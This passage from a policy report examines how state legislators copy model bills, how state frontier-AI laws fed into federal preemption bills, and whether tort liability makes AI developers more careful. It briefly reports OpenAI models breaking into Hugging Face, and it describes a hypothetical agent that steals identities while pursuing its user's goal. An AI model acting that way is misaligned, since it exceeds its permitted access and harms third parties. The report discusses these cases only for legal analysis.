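In 2019, the Center for Public Integrity, USA Today and The Arizona Republic published the results of the largest search for copied bills, which took two years. Reporters compared known model bills with nearly one million bills introduced in the 50 states and Congress over eight years. They found at least 10,000 bills that legislators had copied almost entirely from the models, and more than 2,100 of those became law.

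More than 4,000 of the copied bills benefited industry, but only a little over 80, less than 1% of all copied bills, limited people's ability to sue companies. This counts against the idea that lawsuits are the main reason businesses go to state legislatures.

But some of those 80 spread widely. ALEC's Asbestos Transparency Act requires people with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, to seek money from compensation trusts before they sue a company. That can take up to a year, and many patients die within a year of diagnosis. Legislators introduced the bill in at least 32 states, and 12 passed it. Mark Behrens, a defense lawyer who testified for the bill in at least 13 states, said it only made patients file their trust claims sooner. The Colorado senator who called Behrens as an expert didn't know Behrens worked for the US Chamber of Commerce.

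The reporters interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills. Half knew they had sponsored model legislation, while 20 either didn't know the source or claimed to have written at least part of the bill.

An academic study of ALEC alone found a similar volume of copying. In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin compared nearly 1,000 leaked ALEC proposals with state legislation from 1995 to 2013. They estimated that legislators derived 10,370 bills from the proposals and enacted 1,573 of them, or 15%. That rate is lower than the 21% in the newspapers' investigation, but they also counted bills that shared a model's concepts without its exact words.

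Neither search can measure bills that lobbyists stopped. In internal documents, Amazon ranked "no regulation" first among its preferences, and a company that prevents regulation leaves no copied text to find. Studies of how laws spread have a related bias. They usually look at policies that succeeded, so few would have included the pesticide label bills, most of which failed.

### Which legislators use model bills

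The best-known explanation for copying is that state legislators need the help. Hertel-Fernandez (2014) tested this in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, using an internal ALEC scorecard listing 231 laws based on its proposals in 1995. States passed more of these laws if their legislators spent less time on policy, had less money for staff, and were more conservative. Holding other factors constant, the statistical model predicted about 14 ALEC laws in the state where legislators spent the least time on policy and about two in the state where they spent the most.

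Individual legislators showed the same pattern. In ten states with good records, legislators with no committee leadership role took about 17% of their bills from ALEC, compared with 7% for those with three or more such roles. Committee leaders usually have more staff. The difference was largest among the most conservative legislators (35% against 10%) and too small to distinguish from chance among the most liberal. A shortage of staff therefore seems to lead legislators to copy bills mainly when they already agree with them.

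These are correlations from a single year and a single organization. Legislatures with few staff differ from California's in many other ways, and Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges that the statistics can't show what the same legislators would have done with more help. Interviews make the explanation more plausible. An Oregon representative called ALEC "a great resource." His staff consisted of his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who worked three days a week.

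Hansen and colleagues also found that legislatures with fewer resources copy more from other states. They studied nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread between 1982 and 2014, and rated legislatures by staff funding, length of session and pay. Their model predicted that a law in California, which had the highest rating, would score about 21 points lower for copying than one in New Hampshire, which had the lowest. Staff funding looked like the main reason, but that result did not hold up in a second model that made fewer statistical assumptions.

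Copying can also make a law less effective. Jansa told Route Fifty (*The Problem With Copycat Legislation*, 2022) that states which copied more of their organ donation laws were about 12% less successful at registering donors, perhaps because the copied text didn't suit local conditions.

### Why laws spread from state to state

Researchers studied how policies spread among states before they used computers to compare bill texts. In 1969 the political scientist Jack Walker ranked the states by how early they had adopted 88 programs. New York, Massachusetts and California led, and larger and richer states generally acted sooner. Other states often followed a leader in their own region.

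Charles Shipan and Craig Volden later asked why governments follow each other. In a 2008 study of antismoking rules in the 675 largest US cities, they found evidence of four mechanisms. Applied to states, each would leave different evidence:

| Mechanism | Why a state adopts a law | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | The law worked elsewhere | States wait for results and adopt the versions that worked |
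| Competition | It fears losing business to another state | States act soon after their economic rivals |
| Imitation | It wants to resemble a leading state | States act soon after the leader, whatever the results |
| Coercion | A higher government pressures it | States change course after a federal threat or funding condition |

Similar wording is consistent with all four, so comparing texts can't tell them apart. It could also come from a common source outside government. Garrett and Jansa (LSE, 2015) reported that, on the two issues they studied, legislators relied more on interest groups' model bills than on other states' laws. In such cases, a map of similar laws shows where the group lobbied, not which states influenced each other.

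Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who made the idea of venue shopping prominent in the 1990s, argued that groups losing in one institution take their issue to another, where different people decide and may see the problem differently. To show that a company did this, researchers need a record of what it asked for in each place and when, which they can find in lobbying reports, letters and internal documents but not in the text of a law.

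Learning from results is the least likely of the four mechanisms to explain the spread of frontier AI laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act before California's law took effect, and Illinois legislators copied from both when California's was a few months old. They could have learned that such a law could pass and that companies would accept it, but not whether it prevented accidents.

There is some evidence that federal pressure has influenced state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 29 states that had enacted AI laws by July 1, down from 39 at the same point in 2025. States also passed many laws on child safety and data centers, two subjects the order had said federal law should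 leave to them. But Brennen notes that both subjects would have drawn attention anyway, and found no clear pattern by party or broadband funding among the states that held back.

### How many state AI bills concern liability

Gluck, Do and Rice's *The State of State AI* (2025) provides the most useful count for 2025 because it sorts bills by subject. Their group, the Future of Privacy Forum, tracked 210 bills in 42 states that could affect how private companies develop or use AI, and about 9% became law.

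Only five or six of the bills (2.5%) were mainly about liability. Gluck and colleagues also use a broader category, "liability and accountability," which made up 24% of the bills that directly regulated companies. It includes legal defenses for companies and regulatory sandboxes, which let them test products under looser rules, so many of these bills would reduce companies' legal exposure. They report that 26% of the bills in this category became law, but that figure is probably too high because their rates for each category imply more laws than their overall total.

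Researchers found that Republican bills often focused on liability protections, while Democratic bills tended to emphasize transparency and consumer protection. Illinois's SB 3444 was unusual because it offered liability protections but had a Democratic sponsor.

Other counts of AI bills differ widely because researchers disagree about what to include. For 2025, Brookings' *Why AI Policy Thrives in Some States and Fades in Others* lists 385 bills, while Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*, count more than 1,000. They also count roughly 100 new laws, compared with Brennen's 159 for the same year. Many of the bills in the larger counts would have little effect on companies. Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, identified 3,124 AI bills among about 1.45 million state bills and found that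 one in four only set up a task force, study or report.

Brennen counted 109 laws by July 1, 2026, down from 121 a year earlier. Chatbots had become the most active subject, with more than 100 bills and 14 laws. On December 1 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, reported that nearly every state with a session in 2026 had considered AI legislation. The association objected to proposals that would make developers broadly liable for what users do or what AI systems produce, according to Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*.

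Liability bills are therefore a small share of the state bills AI lobbyists follow. They can still be important, because a single statute can change the outcome of every lawsuit it covers.

### How much AI bills copy each other

*Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a 2026 conference paper, compared more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. It found that copying between states was rare and mostly limited to definitions, while repetition within a state was common, often because legislators reintroduce failed bills. *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, a Georgia Tech study, also found limited reuse of text between states.

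These results can be consistent with the six similar chatbot bills and the passages Illinois took from California and New York. Most of that copying happened in 2026, after the period the conference paper covers, and an average over 600 bills on subjects from hiring to deepfakes can hide a few closely related groups. Copying even a definition can matter, since the definition can determine whether a chatbot inside another app counts or how many deaths make an accident a catastrophe.

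Researchers have also begun to trace AI bills to model bills. The ACLU (2026) compared AI legislation with two model bills, one from Workday, which sells software for managing employees, and one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. Tech Policy Press' *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* reports that the Lawyers' Committee text was the basis for a federal bill in 2024 and shares substantial language with other bills. Shared wording therefore comes from advocacy groups as well as companies, as the consumer groups' chatbot bill also shows.

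Copying is easier to see in documents that get less scrutiny than bills. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) finds passages from a template by TeachAI, an education initiative, in West Virginia's and Utah's advice to schools.

### Do AI companies choose legislatures with few staff?

OpenAI has mainly targeted California, New York and Illinois. Hansen and colleagues describe Illinois's legislature as fairly professional, and California's had the highest professionalism rating in their data. New York's legislature has no limit on how long it meets. OpenAI would have started in other states if it had wanted legislators who would accept its text because they had no time to write their own.

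In the ALEC data for 1995, legislators introduced the most ALEC bills in Illinois, California, Hawaii and New York, yet California and New York were near the bottom for enacting them. A group's bills can thus be introduced in very different states from those where they pass. The research on staff explains where ready-made text becomes law, but it doesn't predict that companies will stay away from large, well-staffed legislatures.

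California, New York and Illinois have many AI users and were likely to regulate AI whether or not companies took part, so companies also had these reasons to lobby there. *Regulating AI in State Governments* (2026) found that wealthier states with more professional legislatures were more likely to adopt AI policies, and that being near another adopter made no clear difference. Greta Joynes, a technology lobbyist, described clients as working at the federal level and "playing Whac-a-Mole at the state level," according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts*. Her description suggests that companies were reacting to bills more than choosing weak legislatures.

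Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) and a companion article reported that Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying spending on bills such as the RAISE Act, and that Anthropic first registered to lobby in the state in July 2025, a month after the legislature passed the act.

Besides drafting bills, companies can influence a professional legislature through campaign contributions. The political scientist Lynda Powell, whose work Hertel-Fernandez discusses, argues that donors have more influence where legislators are full-time and well paid, because a seat is worth more and campaigns cost more. Technology interests supplied at least 20% of contributions to outside groups active in California's 2026 legislative races, according to CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026). That share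 alone doesn't show that the contributions changed anyone's vote.

A better test would compare companies' drafts with the final laws in many states, to see whether legislators with less help keep the companies' wording more often. Amazon's quick success in Virginia and Google's mixed results in Hawaii support different conclusions, and three frontier AI laws are too few for statistical analysis. Companies rarely publish the drafts this test would need.

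## How state AI laws shape the bills in Congress

Lehane expects the matching state laws on frontier AI to become the basis of a federal one. Events in 2026 partly support this. Two House proposals contain passages from the state laws, but both would override those laws, and Congress had passed neither by the November elections. Both proposals would probably still allow ordinary negligence suits against developers.

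### From a ban on state laws to a bill that copies them

OpenAI asked for federal preemption in March 2025, before any state had a frontier AI law. That summer, Congress considered a much broader version in a budget bill, which would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that restrict AI. Negotiators later cut the ban to five years. In July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

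President Trump then acted without Congress. His December 2025 order threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens," Biometric Update reported.

By June, some supporters of preemption were offering federal safety rules in return. The 2025 ban would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing," according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had backed that ban, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Bullock reports that Trahan wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support the bill.

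### Which passages came from the states

The draft's 45 sections cover many subjects, including schools and labor statistics. The state laws mainly influenced the section on transparency and incident reports. Bullock found that some of that section's provisions were "lifted almost verbatim" from California's SB 53. The draft would also have given companies 15 days to report incidents, as California does, while New York and Illinois allow three.

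In July, Obernolte introduced a revised, narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its definition of catastrophic risk includes California's odd phrase "theft by false pretense," which Illinois had already copied. Like Illinois's SB 315, it requires an auditor with "demonstrated competence to perform the audit" and forbids the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other. Illinois legislators had added the audit clause to their bill only in May, so the wording reached a federal bill in about two months.

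| | State laws | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a catastrophe | More than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Same, but not limited to one incident | Same as the states |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable only if someone is hurt | Reportable even if nobody is hurt | Reportable even if nobody is hurt |
| Outside review | Yearly audit, in Illinois only | Licensed reviewer every six months | Yearly audit, plus a licensed reviewer for the very largest developers |
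| Maximum fine for breaking these rules | $1 million to $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |
| State laws overridden | None | Laws "specifically regulating" model development | Laws on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |
| Length of the override | None | Three years | No end date |

The federal versions are stricter than the state laws in some ways. SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face, because no one was hurt. Under the FRONTIER Act, losing control of a frontier model is a reportable incident even if no one is hurt.

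The bill would also cover companies that spend heavily before they earn much. The heavier duties in the state laws start at $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act's duties start at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending, both measured over three years. A company with $300 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over that period would therefore face the federal duties but not the heavier state ones.

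A state proposal can also influence a federal bill without first becoming a working state law. Congress borrowed the idea of licensed private reviewers when the states had barely tried it. In the federal bill, they are called "independent verification organizations," Fathom's name for the reviewers it has promoted in state legislatures. California's version stalled, Connecticut passed only a voluntary pilot, and Virginia replaced a licensing plan with a study.

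The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend work on a model, or its release, if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. This is the bill's strongest power, and none of the three state laws includes it. A first order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days with the possibility of renewal. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. The power responds more to a federal problem than to a state one. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on these grounds.

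Congress used the state AI laws as a template, but only for transparency, audits and incident reports. This supports a weaker claim than Lehane's, which is that matching state laws lead to a federal law. Twenty-four similar state privacy laws have not led to a federal privacy law. The federal stablecoin law kept a role for state regulators, but the AI bills in Congress mostly would not.

### How much state law the bills would override

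Trahan's office said that the June draft would "federalize" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal rules instead. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill would turn the current minimum for AI rules into a maximum.

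The sponsors respond that one set of rules is better than 50, and that federal agencies can enforce it better. Bullock largely agrees about the agencies. The Illinois law doesn't give any agency explicit power to write detailed audit standards, while a federal agency could license auditors and set minimum standards. Bullock called the June draft the best federal plan so far for frontier AI but thought it would do more harm than good as written, because its override of state laws was too broad.

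The disagreement was over the meaning of the words "specifically regulating the development" of a model. Bullock expected courts to consider a state law's practical effect as well as its text. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state chatbot law if companies could obey it only by retraining their models. Bullock considered Idaho's chatbot act an uncertain case, but was more worried about laws that states had not yet written, since AI could become much more dangerous during the three-year override.

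The FRONTIER Act addressed much of this criticism. It overrides state laws on only three subjects, all of which it regulates itself, and expressly exempts laws that protect minors. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says this preemption clause targets laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. But the clause bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations," a phrase still loose enough for California to argue that a law in force since January 2026 imposes nothing new. The summary makes that argument harder to win, though it isn't part of the law.

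### Savings clauses and the right to sue

The exact words of a savings clause can decide whether an injured person still has a case after Congress overrides state law.

The June draft expressly preserved "common law remedies," according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. That phrase covers negligence, which judges developed through the common law. The FRONTIER Act's preemption section omits the phrase but preserves "generally applicable" laws and requirements that do not target AI developers.

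Negligence fits that description too, because the same duty of care applies to drivers, hospitals and AI companies, so all 150 victims in the chlorine example could probably still sue under either version. But the second version would give the developer an argument that the first would not. If the victims said that a careful company would have hired outside experts to test the dosing system, the developer could reply that a verdict for them would create a state rule on third-party testing, one of the subjects the FRONTIER Act reserves for the federal government. It could cite *Durnell*, in which both sides accepted that a duty under tort law counts as a "requirement."

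The victims would have the stronger argument, since the clause preserves generally applicable requirements as well as laws, but they might have to litigate the point for a year or two before anyone considered the missing test. Congress could prevent most of that litigation by restoring the three words from the June draft, but not all of it, because courts can also find that a lawsuit obstructs a federal goal.

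The July version leaves states more freedom to rewrite their liability rules. Under the June draft, if New York had made AI developers strictly liable for disasters, a court might have treated the statute as regulating model development, and the clause preserving common law remedies would not clearly have protected it. The FRONTIER Act overrides only laws on transparency, audits and incident reports, so such a statute would probably survive. A liability shield like SB 3444 would probably survive too, because it imposes no obligation on developers. Companies could therefore keep asking state legislatures for immunity.

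The FRONTIER Act contains one liability shield, for licensed reviewers. If a reviewer failed to notice that the chlorine developer had skipped a test, the victims could not sue the reviewer for carelessness or even recklessness. They would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct, and they could not demand documents until the reviewer had a chance to get the case dismissed. People who lost only property could not sue the reviewer at all, though they and the other victims could still sue the developer.

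A reasonable argument for protecting reviewers is that few firms would accept the work if one mistake could cost them billions of dollars. The government would also have to revoke a reviewer's license if models the reviewer had approved proved unacceptably dangerous, unless the reviewer had identified the problem and the developer ignored it. But reviewers would get stronger protection than SB 3444 offered developers, who would have remained liable for recklessness.

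### OpenAI's position on lawsuits and preemption

OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), two days before the June draft came out. In the nine-page plan's one sentence on liability, the company wrote that developers should have to answer for the worst harms and that liability rules "should not provide blanket safe harbors from responsibility."

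Two months earlier, OpenAI had testified for SB 3444, which would shield careless developers from liability. The June sentence conflicts with that testimony but is consistent with the company's May statement disavowing the shield. It is also a more public commitment than testimony to a state senate committee.

However, OpenAI could support the same shield as SB 3444's again without contradicting its plan. That shield was not a blanket one, because developers had to meet conditions to get it and lost it if they were reckless. A promise that developers should stay liable for negligence would have ruled out such support, but the plan doesn't mention negligence, private lawsuits or a savings clause.

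OpenAI wants Congress to preempt state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks" once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. That would include the three state laws it had praised as the foundation for the framework. States could still pass laws on other subjects, such as protecting young people and teaching people about AI. The request probably doesn't cover ordinary tort law, because that isn't aimed at frontier AI, but it might cover a state statute on developers' liability for catastrophes.

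OpenAI presents this as the last step in reverse federalism, arguing that the states have tested the rules and Congress should now adopt them and go further. It also wants the most capable models to undergo a mandatory evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing center. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

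The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, doubts that OpenAI's plan would work as written. It found that OpenAI had specified preemption far more fully than the tests, definitions and auditors the safety rules depend on. Congress can override state laws in a day, while building a testing agency takes years, so there could be a period without working state or federal rules. The institute also considers liability the hardest part of the plan to define. Lawsuits would give the plan's other duties consequences, but OpenAI offers only a principle for liability.

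OpenAI partly anticipated the objection about timing. It wants CAISI to take on duties gradually as its staff and budget grow, and it wants preemption to follow once the framework is "in place." But that phrase could mean either that Congress has passed the law or that CAISI can do the work. A clause that ended each state rule only when its federal replacement was operating would remove the ambiguity.

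Eight days later Anthropic published a competing plan that would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. If a developer could release its model whatever CAISI found, it would struggle to argue in court, as Monsanto did about its label, that a federal agency had already decided the question. That argument would be stronger if the government had to approve each model, so a law of the kind Anthropic wants would need a clearer savings clause.

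### A duty of care in the Senate

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, began negotiating a tougher bill in September. It would give AI developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relies on Reuters' interviews with aides and others close to the talks.

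The closest state precedent for a duty of care is California's vetoed SB 1047. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all left the duty out. The fact that senators have discussed one suggests that states supply Congress with more than the mild rules companies accept. But the senators may not have taken the idea from California, since a duty of care is a basic idea in negligence law.

The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September, so the effect on lawsuits was unknown. A federal duty of care could help the chlorine victims if they could cite it in a negligence suit, because they would no longer have to argue that the developer owed them a duty. But it could leave them with no claim if the government alone could enforce it and the override covered state tort law.

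The negotiators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Everett and Gold wrote on September 16 in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026) that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the midterms. Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

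Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, predicted that Congress would pass a stronger bill in the first few months of 2027, with tough safety standards, mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, and a narrower override of state laws. Strict liability for developers might also be possible, which would go further than any of the three state laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, also thought a federal standard was possible but did not expect the election to end the patchwork of state laws.

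The votes may be harder to find than Hashim's forecast suggests. Hashim wrote the morning after the election, when Democrats looked likely to hold as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. With 56 senators, they would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. But Revell (2026) noted in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump can still veto any bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so on those numbers Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim thought Trump might sign a bill anyway, partly because AI companies were likely to tone down their opposition.

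Democrats will be able to do some things without Trump's signature. For example, Bracy (2026) pointed out in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* that committee chairs will have subpoena power. If a committee obtained and published a developer's internal test results, injured people could use them as evidence of what the company knew when suing in state courts under existing tort law.

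## Whether liability makes AI developers more careful

Lawsuits compensate people after an accident, but the threat of a lawsuit can also lead a company to take more care to prevent accidents. If it does, a liability shield makes accidents more likely as well as reducing what victims can recover. Economists have looked for this effect among doctors and manufacturers, with conflicting results. Too few suits against AI developers have reached a verdict to test for it in the same way.

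### When a precaution pays for itself

In the chlorine example, a careless developer owes 150 victims $2 million each. Suppose the test it skipped costs $4 million, and skipping it creates a 2% chance of the accident. The developer's expected payout is 2% of $300 million, or $6 million. The test costs less, so even a company that cares only about money will run it.

Under SB 3444, only the Texas victims could sue, and the expected payout would fall to 2% of $180 million, or $3.6 million. The company would then skip the test and save $400,000, although the expected harm to victims would still be $6 million.

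It could avoid looking reckless, and so keep its shield, by cutting its testing budget without asking what the tests were for.

The threat of lawsuits is much weaker if a disaster would cost more than the company has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion could spend $1 billion to reduce the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point. That would prevent $10 billion of expected harm. But the company can't lose more than $50 billion, so the precaution saves it only $500 million in expected payouts, half of what it costs.

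Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. If so, ordinary tort law is too weak for the disasters that worry safety researchers most, even without a liability shield. A shield makes the most difference for disasters that a company could afford to pay for.

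### What damage caps did to childbirth

Some of the best evidence that liability affects care comes from research on childbirth. In *First Do No Harm?*, Currie and MacLeod (2006) studied births from 1989 to 2001 in states that changed their tort laws. They compared births in the same counties under different laws and adjusted for each state's trend. They could also see what happened when a reform ended, because courts struck down some of the laws.

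Currie and MacLeod found that caps on damages for pain and suffering raised the rate of C-sections by about 5% and the rate of preventable complications by 6%. The rate of complications that doctors can't prevent, such as breech births, didn't change, which makes it more likely that the caps caused the increase. They found no effect on newborns' health scores.

A C-section paid about twice as much as an ordinary delivery, so doctors who worried less about lawsuits had a reason to perform more of them. People often assume instead that fear of lawsuits makes doctors operate too much.

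Another reform had the opposite effect. Under joint and several liability, an injured person can collect full damages from any one party at fault. Some states limited this rule to defendants who bore at least half the blame. C-sections then fell by 7% and preventable complications by 13%, probably because doctors and hospitals could no longer count on each other to pay for their mistakes.

The study is a good reason to expect caps and shields to make AI developers less careful, but it doesn't show by how much. Liability could affect developers more than doctors, because a developer could lose billions of dollars of its own. Doctors' insurance covers nearly all claims against them, so they mainly fear the lawsuit itself and the harm to their reputation. But developers may also find it harder to respond to liability. Doctors deliver many babies and know what usually goes wrong, while a developer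 may have to prevent a kind of accident that has never happened.

The medical evidence is also mixed. Currie and MacLeod discuss an earlier study of elderly heart patients that found tort reforms cut medical costs without significantly affecting patients' health.

### Did limits on lawsuits save 24,000 lives?

Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, concluded that limits on lawsuits can save lives. They compared states' rates of accidental death, excluding car accidents, from 1981 to 2000. Death rates were about 3% to 5% lower in states that had adopted any of four reforms, including caps on pain-and-suffering damages. Two other reforms, which let courts consider what the victim's own insurance had paid, were associated with more deaths. Overall, they estimated that the reforms had prevented about 24,000 deaths.

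One proposed explanation is that lower legal costs make medicines, safety equipment and doctors cheaper and easier to find. People may also take more care if they expect less compensation. The data could not show which explanation was right.

The estimate is fragile. When Rubin and Shepherd allowed for each state's trend in death rates, as Currie and MacLeod had done, only one of the four reforms was still associated with fewer deaths, and the evidence for that one was weak. In *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* (2006), they also estimated that tort reforms had led to about 7,500 more road deaths.

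Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2009), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, studied a similar period but left out drug overdoses, which rarely lead to lawsuits. They found that limiting joint liability reduced accidental deaths, whereas Rubin and Shepherd had found no significant effect. The decline was not concentrated in hospitals, which suggests that people were preventing accidents and not just treating victims better.

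Rubin and Shepherd's explanation could apply to AI that makes people safer. If legal costs raised the price of a model that catches prescription errors, some hospitals would go without it and some patients would die. But the explanation doesn't apply to the people in the chlorine example, who never bought anything from the developer. Rubin and Shepherd acknowledge that the standard case for liability assumes the victim and injurer are strangers.

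### Implant makers and their suppliers

Liability can also stop companies from making useful products. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic. Large suppliers then began to withdraw from the whole implant market, where they earned little compared with the possible cost of lawsuits.

*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents for implants, such as heart valves, with patents for other medical devices. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the rest. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but they did not weigh it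 against any injuries avoided.

They say the same thing could happen in AI. A cloud company might stop serving medical AI startups if injured patients could sue it whenever a startup went bankrupt. This is a good reason to exempt companies that only supply computing power, but a weaker reason to exempt frontier developers, because they have much more control over how a model behaves than DuPont had over the design of a jaw implant.

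Lawsuits against the makers themselves did less damage. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. Companies that faced mass lawsuits introduced about 40% fewer new products in the category at issue, but only while the litigation lasted, and they didn't patent less. The devices they introduced afterward had fewer and less severe reported problems. The lawsuits seem to have improved safety, but they typically lasted seven years, long enough for an AI developer to replace its models many times.

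### Weil's plan for disasters nobody could pay for

Weil thinks tort law should be the main tool for governing AI, but not in its present form. Under negligence law, a court asks whether a driver was texting or speeding, not whether the driver should have bought a smaller car. In *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224* (2025), Weil predicts that courts will similarly ask whether an AI developer used established safety methods, not whether it should have released the model at all. If no established method would have prevented the accident, the victims would get nothing. Weil would therefore make developers strictly liable for some AI harms.

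Strict liability doesn't help if the company can't pay. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil proposes charging companies for near misses. Suppose a model causes $10 million of damage before its operators stop it, and experts estimate that one in 100 such incidents would become a disaster that cost $50 billion more than the developer could pay. The court would add punitive damages of $500 million, which is 1% of the unpayable amount. After 100 such incidents, the punitive damages would total $50 billion.

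Under current law, punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and there is no precedent for basing them on a disaster that didn't happen. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to change this. But a legislature can't remove every obstacle. Rubin and Shepherd note that the Supreme Court has generally limited punitive damages to nine times the actual damages, and a $500 million award on $10 million of actual damages would be 50 times. To uphold it, courts would have to count the harm from the disaster the developer narrowly avoided.

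The plan also depends on near misses happening. In a discussion below the article, Weil concedes that it would work poorly if companies expected few warnings before a catastrophe. Companies might also learn to prevent small incidents without making large ones less likely, so Weil would give more weight to incidents whose prevention would also reduce the larger risk.

Weil's third proposal is mandatory insurance, in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could train or release a model only if it found an insurer willing to cover it. Even if the developer underestimated the danger, an insurer with its own money at stake would also have a say in whether to proceed.

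### The bills in Rhode Island and New York

Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill that would have adopted strict liability but not his other proposals. The bill, the General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would be liable if a model injured someone other than its user by doing something that would be negligent, a tort or a crime if a person did it. This applied only if neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model intended or could have anticipated the conduct.

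In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Weil gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent to start a profitable business. The agent steals people's identities, and the user has no way of knowing. Under current law, the victims have to identify a precaution the developer should have taken. Under the bill, they would only have to show that a person who did what the agent did would be liable. The chlorine victims could also win without learning about the missing test.

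A House committee held the bill for further study in February 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* (2025), and the Senate version also stalled. In New York, Bores introduced a similar bill, *Assembly Bill A8833* (New York State Senate, 2025), in June 2025, the month the legislature passed the RAISE Act. Bores's bill went back to committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025), and got no further.

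Legislators in the Rhode Island General Assembly tried again with *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026). The new version covered developers of every size and protected users as well as bystanders. Although the bill was meant to help victims, it also gave developers an "absolute defense," even against ordinary negligence claims, if the model had met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. A developer that carelessly skipped a test could escape all liability if its model behaved no worse than a careful person. A committee held the bill for further study in March 2026, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026).

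That July, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage within a year. The chlorine accident, with 150 people injured and none killed, would qualify only if it also significantly disrupted critical infrastructure.

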